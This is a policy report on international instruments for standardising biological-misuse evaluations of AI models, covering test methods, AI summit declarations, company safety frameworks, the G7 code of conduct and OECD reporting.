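# International instruments for setting biological-misuse evaluation standards for AI models

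## How biological misuse of AI is tested, and what a standard would have to fix

Biological misuse of an AI model means deliberately using it to help obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models and government institutes in several countries run biological capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, or help a person do, that is relevant to such misuse. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and whether it needs stronger safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or vetting who gets access.

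No international body sets rules for running these tests, reporting them or acting on the results. Many agreed texts touch on the subject, from summit declarations to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and governments could in principle build a common standard on several of them. Most of the texts about AI mention biology only as one of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

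Most frontier developers run their own biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. For *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public record of twelve developers in March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published both a detailed method and the results that would trigger action. Developers have published far more since then, but their methods have not converged. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Amazon, complain that studies still differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what they compare the model with, how they score and how they turn a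 score into a verdict.

### The main kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It counts agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to work through a job, as a type of benchmark. Agent tasks raise enough problems of their own to deserve separate treatment.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, usually graded by computer. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a figure of about 52%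 for frontier models by mid-2026. Developers rely heavily on such scores because they are easy to produce and to compare between models.

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight companies' evaluation practices in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out equipment, materials, manual skill and everything else that can go wrong in a real laboratory. They also found that models were close to the ceiling on most public biology benchmarks, so those tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. Harder versions give scores some room to rise. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an older benchmark of ordinary biology research tasks, replacing multiple choice with open answers and making models find the source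 documents themselves. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model, across the same broad families of task.

In expert red-teaming, specialists talk with the model and adapt their approach as they try to draw out harmful help or find weaknesses in the safeguards. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test question about. It is the least repeatable of the methods because the results depend so much on who the experts are and how long they persist. Gupta and colleagues value it as proof that a dangerous capability exists, but say it cannot show on its own whether a model helps non-experts in general.

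Agent tasks come closer to real work, though they take place entirely on a computer. The model receives a goal and a set of tools, plans its own steps and delivers a product, such as a file or a working program. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of such tasks for biosecurity, recommends that a program check the product, so that the score doesn't depend on a human or AI grader's taste, and that testers specify the human comparison group precisely. Chan and colleagues report that every agent tested on these tasks beat the median human expert. But an agent's score depends on both the model and its tools, so the same model may do much better or much worse with different tools.

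Benchmarks, red-teaming and agent tasks test the model itself, while a controlled uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as the internet alone. This difference is called uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult computer-based problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. The novices could use either several language models or only the ordinary internet. Their average accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, the novices with models beat the experts.

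That effect is large, but it was measured on digital tasks and does not automatically carry over to laboratory work. In a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 participants, summarised by Chan and colleagues, access to models brought novices no significant improvement. A null result may, however, reflect a study's design. On one of the eight task sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models gave no measurable advantage. The researchers suspect this was because they had given the human participants the key scientific paper, which removed the part of the job where a model would have helped most. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that readers may take a null result for "no risk" when the design could not have detected any. SecureBio estimates that a well-powered laboratory study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for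 building a benchmark, and doubts that anyone could repeat such a study for every new model. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in the comparison, though nobody seems to dispute the difference in cost.

Any of these methods can test either what a model is capable of or whether its safeguards work. Testers usually measure capability before the developer has added safeguards, and they test the safeguards on the finished product. A low score on a finished product may mean only that the model refused to answer.

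### General-purpose and biological models

These methods were developed for general-purpose models, the large language models behind chatbots, which handle text on any subject. Developers train biological AI models on protein or genome sequences, and these models predict or generate biological designs. Questions in English cannot test a model that takes only DNA sequences as input. Pannu and colleagues propose computational tasks for biological models, and stress that each type of model will need its own methods.

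A standard would also apply to different kinds of developers. A handful of large companies make the leading general-purpose models, while the biological tools are scattered. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 across 76 countries, many with openly published components. A closer assessment of 57 leading tools classed some as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so their makers cannot withdraw them or monitor their use. The harms may differ too. Ho and Berg argue that language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while biological design tools have more effect on how bad the worst outcome could be.

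The distinction between general-purpose and biological models is becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can now operate a biological one on a user's behalf. Testers of a general-purpose model therefore have to specify whether they connected any biological tools to it.

### Five things that "a standard" can mean

People who call for a standard in this field may want shared terms, a test method, a reporting format, a threshold for action or a procedure for checking compliance. To distinguish these, suppose a company has built a general-purpose model called Heron and wants to offer it in two countries, each with a government institute that will test it. Institutes A and B are both competent, and neither has a stake in the result.

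The first problem is that key terms have no agreed meaning. The company assures both institutes that Heron gives novices no significant uplift, but the institutes interpret that claim differently. Safety researchers use "uplift" mostly for gains that might create danger, while researchers on human performance use it for any gain at all. Partly for that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label. "Novice" also varies in meaning. Gupta and colleagues required their biology novices to have completed at least one university-level course in the subject but no degree in it, while some of the novices Zhang and colleagues recruited had studied English or philosophy. If Institute A tests Heron on philosophers and Institute B tests it on biology undergraduates, both will report results for "novices" but will have answered different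 questions.

Even with agreed terms, a standard would have to fix the test method, including the questions, the tools, the number of attempts, the time allowed, whether safeguards are on, and whom the results are compared with. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about capability that omits how testers drew it out "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The developer of Beam, a model released in late 2026, ran its knowledge questions in a single turn without tools and its agent tasks with tools. Details that look trivial can also affect scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. Tool access can have a large effect. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), every model scored below human experts on every biology test except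 one, a literature task on which a search tool raised scores dramatically.

A reporting format is more modest: it requires testers to disclose what they did but doesn't prescribe how they test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew one up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. Among other things, a report should state which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active, how the human comparison group performed and what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that the format covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Such a format would let a reader of the two reports on Heron see why they disagree, but the reader would still not know which institute to believe.

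A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Each company currently judges its models against its own threshold, and the biology results of Gupta and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. They counted uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise earlier work. The model they tested did not reach that threshold in biology, but it passed two subsidiary ones. Judges rated 19% of its assistance as equal to an expert's (the threshold was 10%), and 96% of the assisted work contained technical instruction (the threshold was 70%). A regulator would have had to act on this model if the rules had specified "expert-level instruction", but not if they had specified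 "material uplift".

Finally, someone must confirm that the company tested the version of Heron it released, used the agreed method, and left out nothing inconvenient. This is difficult in biology because publishing the test questions could spread dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. Without such a check, outsiders have to take the developer's word, and Ho and Berg point out that a developer has a commercial reason to test or report too little.

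A technical standard, in the strict sense, is a document that sets terms, methods, reporting or pass marks precisely enough for two organizations to apply them the same way. It can also describe how to check compliance, but the power to demand access to Heron has to come from another source, usually a law or a contract.

### How two competent testers disagree

Both institutes have the same questions and the same copy of Heron. Heron answers 30% correctly from memory alone and 46% with a literature search tool. With internet access, human experts score 35% and novices score 10%. All these figures are invented. In each row of the table, the institutes differ on only one choice.

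| What differs | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no tools, concern if Heron beats it) | Experts, 35%. Heron scores 30%: no concern | Novices, 10%. Heron scores 30%: concern |
| Tool access (expert baseline, concern if Heron beats it) | Off. Heron scores 30%: no concern | On. Heron scores 46%: concern |
| Pass mark (tools on, expert baseline) | Concern from 15 points above experts. Heron is 11 above: no concern | Concern at any score above experts. Heron is 11 above: concern |

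All six verdicts can be reached without anyone making a mistake or hiding anything, and a standard that fixed only the questions would still allow all six. A real study has already produced a result much like the first row. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 0.253, better than novices with only the internet and worse than experts, who scored 0.325. The best model working alone scored 0.492. "Models help novices", "novices with models fall short of experts" and "the model beats the experts" are all accurate summaries of that test.

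There is a serious case against governments fixing every part of a standard at once. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warns against mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour, and a uniform test can still measure the wrong thing. Methods also date quickly, because benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few generations. Once a score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to train for it. These objections apply most to fixed question sets and numerical pass marks. They apply much less to common definitions and honest disclosure, which would stay useful even if every current test turned out to be poor. A working group launched by the security non-profit NTI and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI is starting with definitions and disclosure.

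### The ladder of instruments

An instrument is any agreed text that sets expectations for states or developers. The weakest is the declaration, in which governments state a shared view but make few specific promises. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which acknowledged the potential risks of AI. In a voluntary commitment, a company or government promises specific conduct, and breaking the promise damages only its reputation. A technical standard supplies detail, but nobody has to follow it until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. A regulation is legally binding, so breaching it has legal consequences. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A treaty binds the states that join it and normally applies to companies only when those states pass their own laws.

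Legal force increases roughly in that order, but precision does not. A treaty can bind well over a hundred states without mentioning testing, while the most precise document may not be binding at all. Much therefore depends on how the documents are linked. EU law links them through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

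The rest of this report sorts the instruments by whom they bind, whether they specify how to test, and who checks compliance. A text addressed to governments may place no obligation on Heron's developer, and a promise by one developer does not bind its competitors. If a text requires only that developers "evaluate" biological risk, Institutes A and B can both comply in full and still contradict each other. Compliance may be checked by the developer itself, by an outside institute that depends on the developer's goodwill for access, or by a regulator that can demand the evidence and impose a fine. Under some instruments, nobody checks it.

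## What governments and companies promised at the AI summits

Governments have held four international AI summits since late 2023, in England, South Korea, France and India, and each produced a declaration. AI companies also signed their own promises in Seoul and New Delhi. None of these texts is binding. In Seoul, ministers wrote that a model able to help with biological weapons could pose a severe risk, and sixteen developers promised to decide in advance how much risk would make them hold a model back.

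### Bletchley, November 2023

The first summit met at Bletchley Park and produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They wrote that they were "especially concerned" about the risks of frontier AI "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology" and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration is no more specific than "biotechnology" and does not mention biological weapons.

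The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 counted as frontier AI both highly capable general-purpose models and narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so a model trained only on genome sequences could qualify. The commitments that companies signed in Seoul six months later cover only general-purpose models, which leaves out most makers of specialised biological tools.

The governments' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies, including "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing, while accepting that their approaches "may differ". They encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They set no deadlines for this work and scheduled only another meeting, in 2024.

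On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, this time without China, went slightly further on testing. They joined the leading developers in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on the importance of bringing governments and developers together.

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, would lead a "State of the Science" review of the capabilities and risks of frontier models. This became the International AI Safety Report. Ministers had an interim edition by the time they met in Seoul and expected the final one before the next summit, in France. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but doesn't set tests or thresholds.

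### What the ministers agreed in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed as adopting the Seoul statement. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

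This time the governments explicitly mentioned chemical and biological weapons, recognising that severe risks could come from a model's potential to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using them, or their means of delivery. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on both kinds of weapon and with Security Council Resolution 1540.

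The wording is careful but leaves much open. The ministers recognised that a model might pose this risk, but did not find that any model did. "Non-state actors" includes terrorists and lone individuals, but not a government weapons programme that uses the same model. The statement neither defines "meaningfully" nor gives a baseline for the comparison. Institutes A and B, which both test the imaginary model Heron, could therefore apply the ministers' sentence faithfully and reach opposite verdicts.

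The ministers' statement gives some direction on one point of method, saying that assessing a model may involve measuring dangerous capabilities "in context and without appropriate mitigations". This matches the usual practice, but the wording "may involve" does not oblige anyone to test that way.

In the statement they signed, the ministers also "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. They did not commit to agreeing on a threshold, or even to producing a proposal. The statement is a good deal weaker than the UK Government's press release, which said countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The statement does not use "shared" next to "thresholds".

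Governments also planned to work on guidelines for safety testing through their AI safety institutes and to exchange evaluation datasets "as appropriate", but they set no deadline. This may be the most useful passage in the statement for anyone who wants common biological tests, because a technical standard consists of guidelines and datasets. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), national leaders issued a separate declaration, with an annexed statement of intent on scientific cooperation that led to the Network of government institutes.

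### What the companies promised in Seoul

A day before the ministers finished, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu is from China, which had no participant in the ministers' statement.

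Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in France. A framework is a company's policy for finding, measuring and controlling severe risks from its models. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs, two of which matter most.

Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to the thresholds. Under paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company continues developing and deploying it only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards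 can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose Heron's developer had signed. It might write in its framework that a model giving novices expert-level help towards a biological weapon would be intolerable without safeguards. It then tests Heron and finds that the model can give such help. The developer adds refusal training and monitoring, then tests again to see whether the risk has dropped far enough for Heron to go on sale. If it hasn't and nothing more can be done, the developer must shelve Heron, even though it has already paid for the training.

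The company itself makes every judgement in that sequence, from picking the threshold and designing the test to deciding when the safeguards are good enough. Home governments give input on thresholds "as appropriate", and a company is supposed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its assessments. It should be possible to check whether a threshold has been breached, but the commitments appoint nobody to do so.

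The companies' commitments do not mention biology and refer throughout to "severe risks". They cover it indirectly, because thresholds should align with the international agreements that a company's home government has joined, which for these companies presumably include the Biological Weapons Convention. The governments' statement names biological weapons, but China did not sign it, although a Chinese company signed the commitments.

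In Paragraph V, the companies promised to contribute to, and "take into account", emerging best practice and international standards on assessing AI risk. The signatories have therefore agreed to consider any future standard for biological tests, though they have not agreed to follow it.

Because the science is still developing, the commitments also allow a company's approach to any of the numbered paragraphs to "evolve", as long as the company explains the change publicly. One of those paragraphs contains the promise to hold back a dangerous model, so on a plain reading, a company can revise even that promise without leaving the commitments if it explains why.

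Few people at the time thought the pledges were enough alone. Bengio welcomed them but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, said the companies' thresholds needed to be interoperable, and this is the gap that matters most for testing.

### Paris, February 2025

The ministers' proposals and the companies' frameworks both fell due at the third summit, in Paris. The governments delivered no common thresholds.

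The Paris summit's final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists its priorities, including open and trustworthy AI, avoiding market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better coordination of international governance. "Safe" and "secure" appear only as adjectives in a list, and weapons are not among the priorities. The summit's new bodies dealt with energy use. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the summit set up an observatory on AI's energy impact, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition for sustainable AI.

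The Brussels Times reported that 58 countries backed the statement, including China, France and India. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Late additions may explain the difference. Both sources report that the United States and the United Kingdom did not back it. Their support matters most to a testing standard, because Britain had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, and most of the leading developers are American.

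Commentators who had followed the earlier summits were scathing about the Paris summit. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that Paris was supposed to build on Seoul's promises about thresholds and evaluations but "ignored them entirely". It also complained that the organisers had relegated Bengio's report to a side event. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that the meeting had turned to boosterism and exposed deep divisions between governments.

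These are opinion pieces, but later research supports what they say about thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, written in July 2026, still describes company thresholds as ad hoc and hard to compare, and tries to work out a common minimum from scratch. The reason may be difficulty rather than indifference. The ministers had left themselves under nine months for a hard scientific problem, and even two years later that paper judged the evidence on biology too thin to support a numerical threshold. Still, a government that found the science unready could have said so at the Paris summit and asked for more time, but the subject dropped off the agenda.

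### The frameworks the companies published

The companies kept their promises better than the governments did. Twenty companies have now promised to publish a framework, four of them since Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve that have done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six have published nothing that qualifies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

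Ten of the original sixteen signatories therefore published a framework as promised, though some were late. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still showed NVIDIA, one of the later signatories, without one. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, and neither has Mistral, the best-known developer in France, which hosted the summit set as the deadline. No official body tracks compliance. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions a tracker of the Seoul commitments that appeared after the deadline, but civil society produced it.

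METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares the twelve documents. Eleven of them cover biological risk, usually as part of a chemical and biological or CBRN category. Cohere's instead covers matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The companies' agreement about what to worry about is striking, given that the Seoul text never mentions biology, but they agree much less about what would make them stop. The table draws on METR's comparison.

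| Company | Covers biological risk | Sets capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
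| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No |

Paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments together call for everything in the last three columns. Six of the twelve frameworks, from six of the twenty signatories, include all of it. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine cover when or how often to run evaluations. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so a company could fully comply with any of the other five while making little effort to find out what its model can do.

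The biological thresholds counted as "yes" in the table also differ in kind. Some describe what a model can do, and others describe the harm that might follow.

Anthropic's row is now out of date. The company was the first signatory to have a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, including version 3.0, dated February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor.

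There is a reasonable argument for such a change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers. A company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, and a rival may still create the danger. Google DeepMind similarly writes in its own framework that society gets effective protection only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of it.

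But in Seoul the companies committed to hold back any model that they could not keep below their thresholds, whatever their competitors did. A pledge that lapses when a rival is close behind gives the least protection when the pressure to release is greatest. If the collective action argument is right, it counts against relying on voluntary pledges, since it implies that keeping the important one would put a company at too great a disadvantage unless something obliged its competitors to do the same.

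### New Delhi, February 2026

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the summits' focus shifted from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to real-world impact at the fourth summit, in New Delhi.

The New Delhi Declaration appeared the day after the summit ended. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, counts 89 signatories, many more than in Paris, and credits India's approach of putting innovation, development and inclusion ahead of prescriptive regulation. The headline of Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* sums up the theme fairly well. Since Seoul, summit declarations seem to have gained supporters while becoming less specific. The Seoul ministers' statement included a specific passage on biological weapons, but only 27 countries and the EU supported it.

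Companies signed the Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi. The name resembles that of the Seoul commitments, but the content is almost entirely different. Under the first commitment, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), companies agree to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

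In the other promise, companies promised to strengthen tests of how well their systems handle language and local context for groups that existing tests serve badly. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi*, a news agency report, calls these "multilingual and contextual evaluations" and names Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket among the participants, alongside the global frontier companies. The work is useful, and companies and governments could learn something from it about running comparable tests in many countries. But the promise does not require anyone to test for biological misuse, and it does not renew or replace the thresholds promised in Seoul.

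At the New Delhi summit, the United States rejected "global governance of AI" in principle. In Paris it had only withheld its signature. The rejection considerably narrows the options for a biological standard, because the United States now openly opposes giving an international body authority over American developers, and its consent is the one such an agreement would most need. The objection applies less directly to technical cooperation between institutes, or to a standard that companies adopt for their own reasons.

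### Whether the pledges worked

The best evidence that the pledges had an effect is the spread of the frameworks. METR's original comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and sixteen months later there were twelve. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Anthropic's policy predates the Bletchley summit, and in the announcement of the Seoul commitments an OpenAI executive cited a framework her company had adopted the year before. The commitments probably made the least difference to the leading developers and the most to the next group, such as Amazon, Naver and G42, which now had a public deadline.

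Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The framework must describe the thresholds a developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also asks signatories for a framework. In Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, had called the pledges a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Legislators probably could not have required such documents so soon if companies had not already shown that they could write them.

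The case against the pledges is that the companies' safety frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several measured their own risk relative to that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

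Those scores need careful reading, because the researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and they used standards from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation. They accept that low marks may be natural in so young a field. They also graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do. Comparing AI companies with one another is more damaging. A company that adopted the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difficulty of the science therefore can't explain most of the shortfall, because some competitor has already written the missing commitment.

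The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Two months after it appeared, Anthropic, the top scorer, gave up its unconditional pledge to pause.

The frameworks' legal success is connected to their weak contents. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. It is much easier to catch a company breaking an exact promise than a promise to "consider" a pause. Unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain, it gives careful companies a reason to write less. This is an argument for a common minimum standard for the frameworks, and the Seoul ministers' plan was the closest the summits came to one.

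The pledges got many of the leading developers to put their intentions in writing. Biology benefited more than most subjects, because nearly all of these documents cover it. But the pledges did little to make the intentions firm and didn't standardise them, so two signatories can still test for biological misuse in incompatible ways and both claim to have kept their Seoul commitments.

The next summit in the series will be in Geneva. *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, indicates what may be on the agenda. Drawing on the New Delhi summit, it argues for wider ownership of AI and for standardised monitoring of its effects, with tools that let governments, researchers and communities "test, verify, and improve outcomes". Such monitoring starts once people are using a system, but a check on whether a model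 could help someone make a biological weapon has to come before release. An agenda that simply carries on from New Delhi would not resume the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds, which the Paris summit dropped.

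## The G7 code of conduct, the Council of Europe convention and the United Nations process

AI summits last only a few days, and each new host can change the subject. Governments have also worked on AI through three processes that are harder to abandon. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and companies now report on how they follow it. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, finished a treaty on AI. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI. All three processes cover AI in general, so a common standard for biological tests would have to fit into a text that governments wrote for other purposes.

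### Biological risk in the G7 code

As G7 chair in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process. Its main product was the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, which G7 leaders welcomed in an October 2023 statement (GovInfo, 2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by an American policy group, lists the code's 11 voluntary actions, which include identifying risks, reporting publicly, securing systems and working on technical standards.

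The G7 code of conduct mentions biological risks in its passage on testing. In the version on the Japanese foreign ministry's website, organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are listed first. Its example is that advanced AI might "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" who want to develop, design, acquire or use weapons.

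The G7 wording is broader than what ministers agreed in Seoul seven months later. The Seoul text covers only non-state actors, whereas the word "including" extends the G7 wording to governments, so a developer following the code should also consider help to a state weapons programme. The Seoul text also treats the risk as severe only if a model would "meaningfully assist" someone. The G7 code sets no such minimum, so any lowering of a barrier deserves attention under it.

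The G7 code's broader wording doesn't make it easier to apply. Judging whether a model lowers a barrier requires a baseline, and the G7 didn't specify one, so Institutes A and B could still reach opposite verdicts on the imaginary model Heron.

The G7 went further on procedure than any summit declaration. Developers are to test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, particularly before they deploy it or put it on the market. They are also to keep up-to-date documentation of the tests and use the results to decide how to deal with the risks. Heron's developer would therefore have to test before the launch. But it could meet all these conditions with a short multiple-choice quiz, run securely, repeated once or twice and documented. Under the words "as appropriate", the developer might even decide that biology was not relevant to Heron.

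The code could be made more exact. One of its 11 actions already concerns technical standards, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* confirms that the G7 will review and update the text as necessary. The governments could agree among themselves to add an annex on biological testing, without parliamentary ratification. But the Commission's page also allows each jurisdiction to take its "own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions, whereas a technical standard is meant to make approaches uniform. An annex would need to override that freedom, at least for definitions and test conditions, or Institutes A and B could still use different ones. China is not in the G7, so its developers would have no part in writing the annex and little reason to follow it.

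### How companies report on the code

The G7 code is voluntary, and it would have little effect if nobody knew who was following it. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento called on the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code (UK government, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). The OECD ran a pilot and then launched its reporting framework in February 2025.

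Participating organisations fill in a structured questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their answers. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the subjects include how an organisation identifies risks, protects information, governs its AI work and researches safety. Testing for dangerous capabilities falls under risk identification. Biology has no separate heading, so how much readers learn about biological tests depends largely on how much each company chooses to write.

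The leading developers have taken part in the OECD's reporting framework. The OECD published the first 19 responses in April 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*), and the first round totalled 25 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that filed, along with Fujitsu, NTT and Salesforce (Zawya, *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, 2025). Advisory firms, research bodies and educational institutions also filed.

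This mix of organisations makes the reports hard to use for biology. A company that trains frontier models answers the same questions as an advisory firm that helps clients use them, though only the developer has any reason to test whether a model could help with a weapon. The OECD's analysis of the reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods. This is encouraging, but it is a general trend and can't be used to compare two models.

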